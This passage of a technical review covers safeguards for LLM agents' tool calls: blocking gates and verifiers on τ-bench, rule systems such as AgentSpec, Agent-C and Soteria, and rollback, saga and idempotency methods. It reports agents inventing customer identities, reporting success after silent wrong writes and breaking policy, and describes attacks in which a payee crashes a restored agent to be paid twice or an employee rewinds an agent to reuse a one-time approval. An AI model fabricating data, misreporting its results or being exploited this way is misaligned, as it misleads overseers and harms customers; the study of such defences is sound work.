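That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the agent's results also varied when nothing blocked its calls. Between Ray's two sets of ungated runs, the number of successful attacks in these 389 episodes fell from 45 to 38. In the original travel tasks, the lighter gate blocked no calls, yet 9 attacks succeeded with it and 8 without it. Some of the 5 and 22 attacks may therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs.

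The mathematical argument that ungated logs can mislead doesn't depend on this experiment. Ray recommends that anyone evaluating a gate run the same tasks with and without it, and report whether the agent can observe a block. Repeating the ungated runs several times would also help separate the effect of blocking from chance.

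## How blocking tool calls affects the task

In Ray's experiment, the stricter gate lowered task success, but other researchers have found that blocking calls can raise it. The effect depends on whether the blocked call would have ruined the task anyway, and on whether the agent can find another way to do what the customer asked.

### Scoring a run by its final database

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop, and from its successor, τ²-bench. A language model plays the customer. The agent uses tools to read and change a database, and its instructions include a written policy. At the end, software checks the database, and the run succeeds only if it matches the correct final state for that task.

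A single wrong write can make success impossible. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. The airline's cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists, then cancels it without checking the policy. If the agent has no tool for reinstating a reservation, it can't return the database to the state the task requires. The tool returns no error, so the agent may well report success. *Reason Less, Verify More* calls this a silent wrong state, and found that such states made up 78% of a small model's failures on the airline tasks.

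Blocking the cancellation keeps the database correct. If the agent should have turned the customer down, it then passes as long as it changes nothing else, so tasks like this strongly favour gates.

The score also doesn't reflect how the agent reached the final state. In one shop task, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The tool accepted the invented identity, and the run counted as a success. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a success as safe only if the run contains no policy violation.

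### Coded checks that raised task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested four gates on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. Each gate is a short program that reads the database before a write. One blocks cancellations that the policy forbids, two check changes to baggage and passenger numbers, and the fourth blocks writes to any record the agent hasn't read. Each rejection message gives the agent a reason.

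| Agent | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The repeat makes the GPT-4o-mini result fairly convincing. The GPT-5.2 result has no repeat, and its interval almost reaches zero. The gates also made GPT-4o-mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded from 8% to 26%.

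Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate blocked a tool call. On those 26 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Gated agents passed all 16 runs, while ungated agents passed at most one in 16. The gate takes the booking details from the database, so the lie doesn't affect it.

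All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct according to the reference solutions, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. *Reason Less, Verify More* credits the cancellation gate with almost the whole gain. This is uncertain, because removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. The gates were also tested on the same tasks used to develop them, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

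### A language model as the checker

Sah and colleagues tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. They compared a plain agent with one in which the same model also planned each step and verified each proposed tool call before it ran. In the version shown below, the verifier's prompt included the policy rules. The whole study covered 2,970 runs.

| Model and tasks | Success, plain | Success, verified | Safe success, plain | Safe success, verified |
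|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, and most successful runs still broke the policy. Yet Sah and colleagues report that it intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals on the shop tasks. Their introduction describes this figure as a share of episodes, but the results section defines it as a share of proposals. They conclude that current models can recognise violations but often can't find a compliant alternative after a block.

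Many of the unsafe successes may instead come from violations that the verifier was told to approve, an explanation that fits their data at least as well. An audit of the logs found invented data, such as made-up customer identities, in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. But the verifier's prompt told it to approve every tool that searches for data, including customer lookups, so it would have had to approve the "John Doe" lookup. The 94.1% figure presumably leaves out such violations.

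With the policy-aware verifier, GPT-OSS-20B's low recovery rates were only slightly below its overall success rates. Of the runs with at least one block, it completed 20.9% on the airline tasks and 17.4% on the shop tasks, compared with 23.3% and 21.5% of all runs. Sah and colleagues also report a recovery rate of zero after safety rejections on the shop tasks, but this is based on only three cases.

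Agents rarely had more than one proposal rejected in a row. More than 95% of the 2,414 sequences of rejections contained just one. After three consecutive rejections, the software ran the last proposal anyway, which would be an alarming rule for real payments. This happened in only 28 runs, one of which succeeded. The results barely changed when Sah and colleagues counted all 28 as failures.

The "verifier tax" of the title is the extra computation. Agents with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as plain agents. Much of the increase comes from running the planner and the verifier at every step, whether or not they block anything. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* make no model calls.

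### Why the results differ

The disagreement is mostly about the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, neither study found that blocking calls improved task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* explains that τ²-bench's shop tools already reject many forbidden writes, so a gate adds little. Its shop gates lowered success from 40 of 64 runs to 37, largely because a bug blocked some corrected retries.

On the airline tasks, the plain agents had similar success rates in both studies, except for GPT-5.2, so general ability probably isn't the main reason. The kind of rule seems to matter more. After a blocked cancellation, the agent may have nothing left to do, but if a gate blocks a flight change because the agent hasn't identified the customer, the agent has to ask for details, look them up and propose the change again. One of Sah and colleagues' agents did this after the verifier rejected a flight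 change, but it had to get several steps right in a row.

The measures of success differ too. *Reason Less, Verify More* counts any run that ends with the right database as a success in its headline figures, and none of its four gates checks the customer's identity. Some of the additional successes might therefore fail Sah and colleagues' audit.

The type of checker also matters. A program can compare a booking date with a 24-hour limit without error, while a language model has to judge whether the limit applies. Neither study tried the other's checker, but Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. They protected an agent built on Qwen3-32B with either DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, or rules coded in AgentSpec. Both blocked calls by returning an error message.

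On τ-bench's shop tasks, the unguarded agent completed 25.5% without a violation. Coded rules raised this to 37.4%, and DynaGuard lowered it to 9.6%. On the airline tasks, coded rules raised it from 17.3% to 38.7%, while DynaGuard left it at 17.0%. DynaGuard is just one 8-billion-parameter judge, and a stronger one might do better. But the results are good evidence that the same response to a violation can help or harm the task depending on which calls trigger it.

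### One rule, three checks

The shop's policy in τ-bench requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and ZIP code, before doing anything else. In one task, Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives her order number. The agent guarded by DynaGuard immediately called "get_order_details" and told her what was in the order without confirming her identity. AgentSpec, Agent-C and Soteria would each check this call differently.

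*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules with a trigger, conditions and a response. Here the trigger would be a call to "get_order_details", and the condition would be that no identity lookup has succeeded earlier in the run. The developer writes the condition as a short Python function. The response could be to end the run, ask a person, run a different action or make the model reconsider.

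Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' own system, uses logical formulas about the order of calls. Before any call to "get_order_details", their formula requires an earlier call to "find_user_id_by_email" that meets three conditions:

- The lookup found a user.
- The order exists.
- The order belongs to that user.

The last condition stops a customer from identifying herself correctly and then opening someone else's order.

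Agent-C checks the formula before the call runs. It adds the proposed call to the history and tests whether any continuation could still obey the rules, using a solver. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. This is essentially the Good(P) test from Ray's theorem. If the call to "get_order_details" fails this test, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another, with a penalty against repeating it. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose. With their models, Agent-C has to request a whole new reply.

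*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) starts earlier, by having the agent write a plan, with branches for different situations, before it calls any tools. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every branch obeys the rules. A plan that skips the identity lookup and goes straight to the order details fails, and the planner gets up to eight attempts to repair it. The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each call. If the agent tries to get the order details without the lookup, the monitor blocks the call, and the agent can consult the plan's remaining steps, which would begin with the lookup.

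Planning also helps with rules that something must eventually happen, which an ordinary gate can't enforce. For example, one rule from He and colleagues requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can reject any plan with a successful branch that omits this step.

Each of these checks is only as good as the rule it enforces. Agent-C's formula doesn't require the email address to have come from the customer, so an agent that already had the owner's address from another source could use it in the lookup and pass the check. Sah and colleagues suggest a gate that rejects identifiers that don't come from earlier tool results, but they haven't tested it.

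### Safety, completion and delay

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 risky requests to a coding agent. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended fault. In a test with household robots, AgentSpec eliminated hazardous actions, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run.

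With Agent-C, none of the models broke a rule. Qwen3-32B completed 53.3% of the shop tasks, compared with 37.4% with AgentSpec. On the airline tasks it did slightly worse with Agent-C, completing 35.8% compared with 38.7%. Stronger models gained modestly, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from 76.5% to 80.5% on the shop tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks. The benefit was larger in 17 shop tasks with a malicious customer, where the unguarded Claude model caused the intended harm 29% of the time and Agent-C reduced this to zero. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guard.

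Agent-C's completion figures count only runs without violations, so preventing violations can raise them even if the agent finishes no more tasks. He et al. report completion with and without this condition. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon is a set of longer tasks, from which they used 43 involving files, documents and terminal commands.

| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed with Soteria, all without a violation |
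|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria helped the agent finish many more of the customer-service tasks. On Toolathlon, it led the agent to complete more tasks compliantly but fewer tasks overall.

In component tests on the airline tasks, He and colleagues gave agents verified plans and compared their results with the blocking monitor on and off. Blocking didn't reduce completion for either model. Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks in both conditions, but the monitor raised the share completed without a violation from 38% to 62%. GPT-5.4-mini's completion rose from 54% to 60% with the monitor, a difference of only three tasks. He and colleagues didn't test the monitor without a plan, so they haven't shown how much the plan helps an agent recover from a blocked call.

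He et al. describe the monitor's running time as negligible, but planning is expensive. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without a guardrail, because Soteria makes a new plan whenever the customer replies. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria lowered the cost from 97 cents to 43.

The perfect compliance of both systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because violations are measured against the same rules the systems enforce. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others while auditing their results. The comparisons with AgentSpec have a similar weakness because rival teams wrote its rules. AgentSpec's conditions can examine the whole run, so a missed identity check could come from a flaw in a particular rule rather than a limit of the language.

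### What the agent receives after a block

Researchers have tested most of the possible responses to a violation but have rarely compared them. The table covers the five studies in this section.

| Response | Evidence | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Silent no-op | None | Against any kind of message |
| Error message with a reason | GPT-4o-mini's success rose by 12.4 points | Against a message without a reason |
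| Substituted action | Simulated cars obeyed the rules in all eight scenarios | Against rejecting the action |
| Human approval | Reviewers allowed 58 of 333 flagged programs | Effect on task completion |
| Ending the run | Robot hazards fell to zero | Against letting the robot try again |

A silent no-op seems the worst choice for an agent that makes payments. Without a message, the agent might assume that a refund went through and tell the customer so, or propose it repeatedly. An error message avoids this, and including a reason should help the agent choose its next step. *Reason Less, Verify More* acknowledges that some of the gain it reports may come from the information in the message rather than from blocking the call. But a reason doesn't always help. On one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five runs.

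Kamath and colleagues compared two ways of getting another call from the model after one is rejected. With Qwen3-8B, backing up and regenerating only the rejected call gave 42.1% completion on the shop tasks, compared with 36.5% when Agent-C requested a whole new reply. Regenerating only the call also used about 40% fewer output tokens. Both methods let the model choose the next action, whereas AgentSpec can substitute one the developer chose in advance, such as a longer following distance when another car is within 10 metres. Choosing an action in advance is easier for driving than for customer service, where the right alternative depends on what the customer wants.

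Human approval suits rules that are deliberately broad. In AgentSpec's evaluation, the researchers themselves acted as reviewers and let through 24 programs that a rule had flagged for unsafe handling of stored data, because the code was harmless. They examined each program carefully, whereas busy users might approve more than they should. AgentSpec's timings also exclude the wait for the reviewer's answer.

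Ending the run is simplest when the agent hasn't changed anything yet. A robot that stops before pouring water on a laptop has done no damage, but stopping halfway through a bank transfer could leave the money withdrawn from one account and never deposited in the other. Before ending a run, the harness should check which calls have committed and whether any need a follow-up.

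## Undoing tool calls: saved state, compensating actions and delayed commit

A gate has to allow or block a tool call before anyone knows exactly what the call will do. Letting the agent act, checking the result and undoing it if it is wrong is sometimes easier. Suppose an agent writes a 60-line script to rename an online shop's 4,000 product photos. Few people would spot a mistake by reading the script, but anyone who opens the folder afterwards can see that photos of lamps have been named as chairs.

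Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for this approach with language models. They argue that code is hard to understand, so people should often judge what an action did rather than what an agent proposes to do. Their software therefore lets users undo actions. For actions that can't be undone, it limits in advance what the agent can access. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but give the agent no access to their bank.

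Patil and colleagues accept that for some work, such as an audit report, it may be better to check the process than the result, since a bad audit can produce a tidy report. The person checking a result also has to look before a mistake spreads and know what should have stayed the same.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last problem by having the user list what should change and what should not. If an agent postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight already booked should not. A separate model call then compares new screenshots with both lists. In a 37-person study, participants reported more trust and more control over recovery than with a chat interface. The study replayed the same executions in both interfaces, so trust rose even though the agent did no better. The added trust could be a problem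 if people check less carefully when they see an undo button.

Several later systems save and restore more of an agent's surroundings. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists DeltaBox, which rolls back files and running processes, and AgentRewind, which saves the agent's context together with its environment. But *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability.

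### Saving what the undo will need

The most direct way to reverse an action is to save the old state first. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, do this in software that coordinates several agents working on the same system. Each tool that makes a reversible change has three parts:

1. **Prepare** runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the undo will need in a temporary folder.
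2. **Exec** performs the action.
3. **Reverse** is a script that the software can run later to restore the earlier state.

Lyu and colleagues use the example of "DROP DATABASE foo", which deletes a database called foo. The prepare step exports the database's structure and all its rows, the exec step deletes the database, and the reverse step rebuilds it from the export. Nobody could write the reverse step after the deletion, because the command contains only the database's name.

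The same problem affects any action that destroys information. Suppose an action a turns two different starting states, s₁ and s₂, into the same final state, so that a(s₁) = a(s₂). A script that reads only the final state can't determine which starting state to restore. A database with ten orders and one with ten thousand look the same once deleted, so the software has to save something beforehand that distinguishes them. Sometimes a single value is enough. For example, to reverse a command that sets the number of running copies of a service to five, the software needs only the previous number.

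Prior-state capture can miss data if other people are using the database. An order that arrives between the export and the deletion is deleted without being saved, unless the prepare step also blocks new orders.

The saved state also has to last until someone has judged the result. Lyu and colleagues' software clears the temporary folder when the agent's session commits, because it does not allow undo after that point. This suits their purpose of resolving conflicts between agents while they run, but a manager who discovers the next morning that the agent deleted the wrong database would need a separate backup.

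For calls to web services, Patil and colleagues' software keeps a table of actions and their known reversals. If an action isn't in the table, a language model proposes a reversal and the software records whether it worked. The researchers accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of call. That risk is reasonable for a misplaced chat message, but not for an action that could destroy the only copy of a database. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to those calls.

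For databases, Patil and colleagues offer two options. In the first, the model writes a reversal, and the software tests it on a miniature database that the model also creates. This test can easily miss mistakes. Suppose the action hides every out-of-stock product, and the reversal makes every hidden product visible again. The reversal passes the test if the miniature database contains no products that were already hidden, but in the real shop it would also reveal products the owner had hidden on purpose.

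The second option is to keep the database transaction open until the user chooses to commit or undo it. The database itself then guarantees the undo, but other users may have to wait.

Reverse scripts seem practical in at least some settings. Lyu and colleagues had one agent build tools for a second agent, which worked through 71 tasks on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. All 12 tools in the resulting library that changed something had an executable reversal. Kubernetes is a favourable case because much of its configuration is text that software can save and reapply. The experiment measured whether the agents completed their tasks, so it doesn't show how often the reversals would restore the right state.

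### Cancelling a trip in reverse order

An agent that books a trip can't undo the booking by restoring the airline's database from a saved copy. It has to send the airline a cancellation request, which is a compensating action.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this in 1987. A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, which can mean locking data until it finishes. That is impractical for a process that lasts hours or involves several companies. Garcia-Molina and Salem divided such a process into smaller transactions T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits by itself and has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. They called the whole process a saga. If Tⱼ fails, the saga runs

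T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language-model agents and uses travel as its main example. Suppose an agent books a 300-dollar flight and a 200-dollar hotel, emails a client the traveller's arrival time, and then finds that no rental cars are left. The agent can cancel the hotel for free, but cancelling the flight costs 30 dollars.

| Step | Money spent so far | Other effects |
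|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | 300 dollars | The airline reserves a seat |
| Book the hotel | 500 dollars | The hotel reserves a room |
| Email the client | 500 dollars | The client expects a visit |
| Try to book a car | 500 dollars | None, as the booking fails |
| Email a correction | 500 dollars | The client has two emails |
| Cancel the hotel | 300 dollars | The hotel releases the room |
| Cancel the flight | 30 dollars | The airline releases the seat |

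Although every compensating action worked, the traveller has still lost 30 dollars and the client has still read the first email. Chang and Geng's saga is meant to reach a consistent state that is acceptable to everyone involved. They write in places that a failed saga returns to its original state, but this is too strong, because their own flight-booking agent cancels "with applicable fees".

The order of cancellation matters because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If the agent tries to cancel the hotel first and the hotel refuses, the traveller still has a flight and a room, and could take a taxi. If the agent cancels the flight first and the hotel then refuses, the traveller has paid 200 dollars for a room and has no flight to get there.

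A better plan would have avoided most of the damage. If the agent had tried to book the car first and sent the email last, the failed booking would have left nothing to undo and no email to correct. In general, steps that are likely to fail should come early and steps that are hard to reverse should come late. This isn't always possible. For example, the agent can't choose the hotel dates until it knows when the flight arrives.

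### How much to cancel

An agent may also have to undo part of its work because the user changes their mind. Zhai and colleagues propose that the agent find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, reverse what it can from that point on, and continue from there. They tested this rule in 1,008 runs with simulated tools, using the language model DeepSeek-V3. The results were about as good as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

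Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to this point minimizes cost, under assumptions such as that going further back never costs less. But the rule can cancel too much, because it reverses everything after that point. Suppose the traveller asks for a morning flight instead of an evening one on the same day. The flight is the earliest conflict, so the agent also cancels the hotel booked after it, even though the room still suits the trip.

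Chang and Geng instead record which steps depend on which, and under what condition. If the hotel booking depends only on the arrival date, switching to another flight that arrives the same day doesn't affect the booking. This takes less work when the record is complete, but a missing dependency could leave the traveller with a room for the wrong night.

### The evidence from SagaLLM and STRATUS

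Chang and Geng gave four language models written scheduling problems, some of which changed partway through. No agent booked or cancelled anything, so the experiments provide little evidence about compensation. In one problem, friends had to collect each other from an airport and run errands before a wedding photo at 3 p.m. At 1 p.m., an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport. In its new schedule, DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:05, although under the original plan he had been there since 12:40.

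This kind of mistake would be serious during a real cancellation, because an agent that loses track of what it has already booked can't cancel the right things. Chang and Geng's remedy is to log completed actions outside the model's context, along with booking references and cancellation deadlines. This is sensible whether or not their system performs well. They state that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they report no success rate for it, and they also describe GPT-o1's schedule, which had everyone at the venue by 2:40, as feasible.

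STRATUS (2025), a multi-agent system that keeps cloud services running, has a safety rule called transactional no-regression. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the rule as acting as a rollback mechanism. The name suggests that a failed repair should leave the service no worse than before, which would be more realistic than restoring the exact prior state of a service that customers are using. The survey found that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, and it identified only one study of agent applications in production.

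### When the undo fails

Some actions have no inverse and no good compensation. Lyu and colleagues label tools that send external mail or make payments "unrecoverable" and delay their execution. Patil and colleagues rely on permissions, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. Their implementation is crude, because it decides which credentials to release by searching the user's prompt for the name of a service. The prompt "don't post this on Slack" would presumably unlock the Slack account.

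A compensating action can also fail. The hotel's deadline for free cancellation may pass while the agent is looking for a car, or the hotel's website may be down. The agent can try again, but only if repeating the action is harmless. Cancelling the same room twice usually is, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. If repeated attempts fail, the software should pass the problem to a person, along with a list of the actions that have not been undone.

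In Yang and colleagues' tests, their system restored the protected earlier state in four of the six trials that tested recovery. Two agents without their interface restored it in none of three trials and none of five, but neither had a restore function. Their system also shows the user a preview before a rollback and marks the effects that it can't compensate for automatically, so users at least know not to rely on undoing them.

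The undo may also come too late because someone has already acted on the change. Each step of a saga commits immediately, so other people can see it before the whole saga has succeeded. The client in the booking example may have reserved a meeting room after the first email. A late undo can also do new damage. In the database example, if customers have placed 40 orders in a replacement database since the deletion, loading the old export over it could erase those orders.

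Lyu and colleagues deal with this problem among agents that their software coordinates. In one test, a faulty update had left several services running the wrong version of a program. One agent repaired the services while another copied one service's settings to prepare a trial release. The second agent read the settings before the repair, so the trial release had the faulty version, but both agents reported success.

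The software ranks the agents at the start and is designed to produce the same result as if they had worked one after another in that order. If a change arrives out of order, the software can use the reverse scripts to undo later-ranked changes and then reapply them. If a change affects something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the software notifies that agent, which decides what to repair. In the trial-release test, the second agent was notified this way and fixed the version with a single call.

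Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. With their software, the agents finished 1.4 times as fast as when they ran one at a time, but their success rate was about 5 percentage points lower. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The method works only for agents that use the software, so a client who has already read an email never gets a notice.

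### A restored agent that pays twice

As with the refund in the first example, an agent whose memory is rolled back past a payment may pay again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how a payee could exploit this:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint of the agent's state.
2. The agent creates a reference number and transfers 500 dollars to Bob.
3. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent.
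4. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.
5. The agent, which has no record of the payment, creates a new reference number and transfers another 500 dollars.

Bob now has 1,000 dollars. Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records, and Bob can crash the agent again to get more.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and the coding tool Claude Code, running the language model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They also surveyed 12 frameworks for building or running agents and found reports of repeated or leftover side effects for every one. None guaranteed that each tool call would take effect exactly once.

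Banks and payment companies normally prevent double payments with an idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request count once. The bank stores the key with the result of the first request. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result without moving money again. In the experiment, the reference number served as the key, but this protection failed because the agent created a new reference number.

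Zheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the way language models behave. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, small rounding differences can make a model write a different request after a restore. However, an ordinary program that picked a new random reference after a restart would also pay twice. Programmers can avoid this by saving the reference before using it, and a harness could do the same. For example, it could create one key for invoice 812 before the checkpoint and attach it to every attempt to pay that invoice. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. The harness would have to detect that two calls are for the same invoice, which is harder if the agent changes the amount or the description.

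An agent can make a double payment even without restoring a saved state. *UndoBench* (2026) describes a tool that fails without reporting whether the payment went through. If the agent tries again, it may charge the account twice. It is safer to check with the bank first or to repeat the request with the same idempotency key.

Zheng and colleagues' proposed defence, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log:

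- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the software returns the recorded result without running the call again.
- If the call differs in an important way, such as the recipient, the software blocks it and shows the agent the earlier call. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task.
- If the call would reuse a one-time approval, the software warns the agent before the attempt.

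In the last case, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. This attack worked in both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed when the server also kept a list of used approvals, because rewinding the agent didn't change that list.

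Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested ACRFence. The comparison would be its weak point, since a mistake could let a duplicate through or treat a genuine second payment to Bob as a repeat. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a recovery system called Crab supplies stored responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

### Waiting before an effect becomes real

The double payment is an example of the output-commit problem in distributed computing. A program that returns to a checkpoint can recover its own data, but it can't take back what it has already sent to the outside world. If a cash machine pays out 100 dollars and then restarts from before the withdrawal, the customer has the cash but the account balance still includes it. The standard solution is to release an output only after saving enough information to recover the state that produced it.

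For a payment agent, this means writing the amount, the recipient and the idempotency key to a permanent log before contacting the bank. If the agent then crashes, the harness can repeat the request with the same key, whether or not the bank received the first one. This very short delay ensures that the agent's records match its payments, but finding out whether a payment is a good idea may mean holding it for longer while someone checks it.

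A staging copy gives that person something concrete to check. The agent works on a copy, the person compares it with the original, and the software publishes the changes if they look right. In the photo example, the shop's owner could look through the renamed files before any customer saw them. This keeps much of the advantage of judging a result, but the check happens before the result takes effect. Programmers already do this with Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. Patil and colleagues also use Git for an agent's file changes, but only in the folder the user has chosen.

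Patil and colleagues also suggest a dry run, in which a service predicts what a call would do without executing it. Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes already offer some dry runs. Before the agent booked the flight, a dry run could have shown that no cars were available. Even when a dry run finds a car, another customer might take it before the agent books it.

Email is one of the easiest effects to delay. If the mail system holds the message to the client until the car is booked, the failed trip in the example costs 30 dollars and leaves no emails to correct. Lyu and colleagues similarly prevent an agent from sending external mail or making a payment until every agent with an earlier rank has committed, so no earlier agent can change the facts on which the message or payment depends. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*,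 also wants software that controls agents to be able to defer an action until a condition is met, rather than only allow or deny it.

Delaying the commit has its own problems. Some systems have no useful staging copy. Lyu and colleagues point out, for example, that a live Kubernetes cluster or another company's service can't be duplicated and later merged back. Even with files, someone else may change the original while the agent works on the copy. Git can automatically combine edits to different lines of a program, but the combined program may not run.

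Keeping other agents away from the original avoids that problem but can take up most of the time that parallel work saves. Lyu and colleagues had each agent lock whatever it read or changed until it finished. Agents tend to read widely before they act, so they often ended up waiting for each other's locks. This happened 0.81 times per trial on average, and each time one agent had to undo its work and start again. The agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have working one at a time.

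The most basic limit of delayed commit is that later steps often need the real result of an earlier one. An agent repairing a server has to apply a fix and observe what happens before choosing the next one. A flight booked only in a staging copy has no confirmation number, and the airline may sell the seat or raise the price in the meantime. If the agent assumes a price of 300 dollars and the fare rises to 340, the hotel it chose may no longer fit the budget. An agent can also get stuck, as with the edit automaton that holds a payment until it is confirmed.

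In the booking example, the email can wait because no other step depends on it. The flight is harder to delay, because the agent needs the arrival time to book the hotel and the car. If the airline lets customers reserve a seat for a day without paying, the agent could reserve one, look for a hotel and a car, and pay only once it has found both.

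## Testing which tool calls can be undone

To hold back an email until the rest of a trip is booked, a harness must identify the email as hard to undo before the call runs. Few researchers have tested such judgements by trying to undo the calls. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 offer any kind of rollback, and fewer can reverse an effect in the outside world.

In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools by how far their effects can be reversed and ran recovery experiments on a few of them. Both work at Two Much Labs, a company in Singapore, and they evaluate their own classifier. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The sample is small compared with the 177,436 published MCP tools in an analysis cited by *An Empirical Study of Model Context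 Protocol Applications* (2026).

### Five classes and three conditions

The ratings refine the earlier distinction between reversible, compensable and irreversible effects.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact prior state | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
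| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act without explicit approval |

A call belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- A version history or a copy made before the call records the full prior state.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
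- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

For example, an audit log may record an employee's old salary, which meets the first condition. But the tool call fails the second if the agent has no permission to edit the payroll.

Disclosure fails the third, because deleting a public post doesn't make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give an R4 rating to any call meant to deliver content to outsiders, and an operator can't lower that rating while the call still discloses something.

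The rating covers only the change itself, not any notifications it automatically triggers. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even though everyone invited gets an email. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts such notifications may give a higher rating.

The classifier looks up the tool's rating before each call, and some rules lower the rating for particular arguments, such as a request to preview a file edit without making it. It rates unrecognised tools R4. By default, the software requires approval for calls rated R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the application's existing permissions. A private file edit can count as R1 if the harness confirms beforehand that it has saved the old version. In the experiments, an edit without a saved copy was rated R4.

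Waghmare and Sufi rated 333 of the 536 tools R0. Of the 203 that change something, they considered 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable.

### How an undo can erase a colleague's work

Restoring an exact copy of the old state can be a mistake. If an agent makes an error on a shop's information page and a colleague edits the same page before anyone notices, restoring the old version would also erase the colleague's edit.

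| Time | Event | Returns accepted for | Postage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness saves a copy | 30 days | 5 dollars |
| 10:01 | The agent makes a wrong edit | 60 days | 5 dollars |
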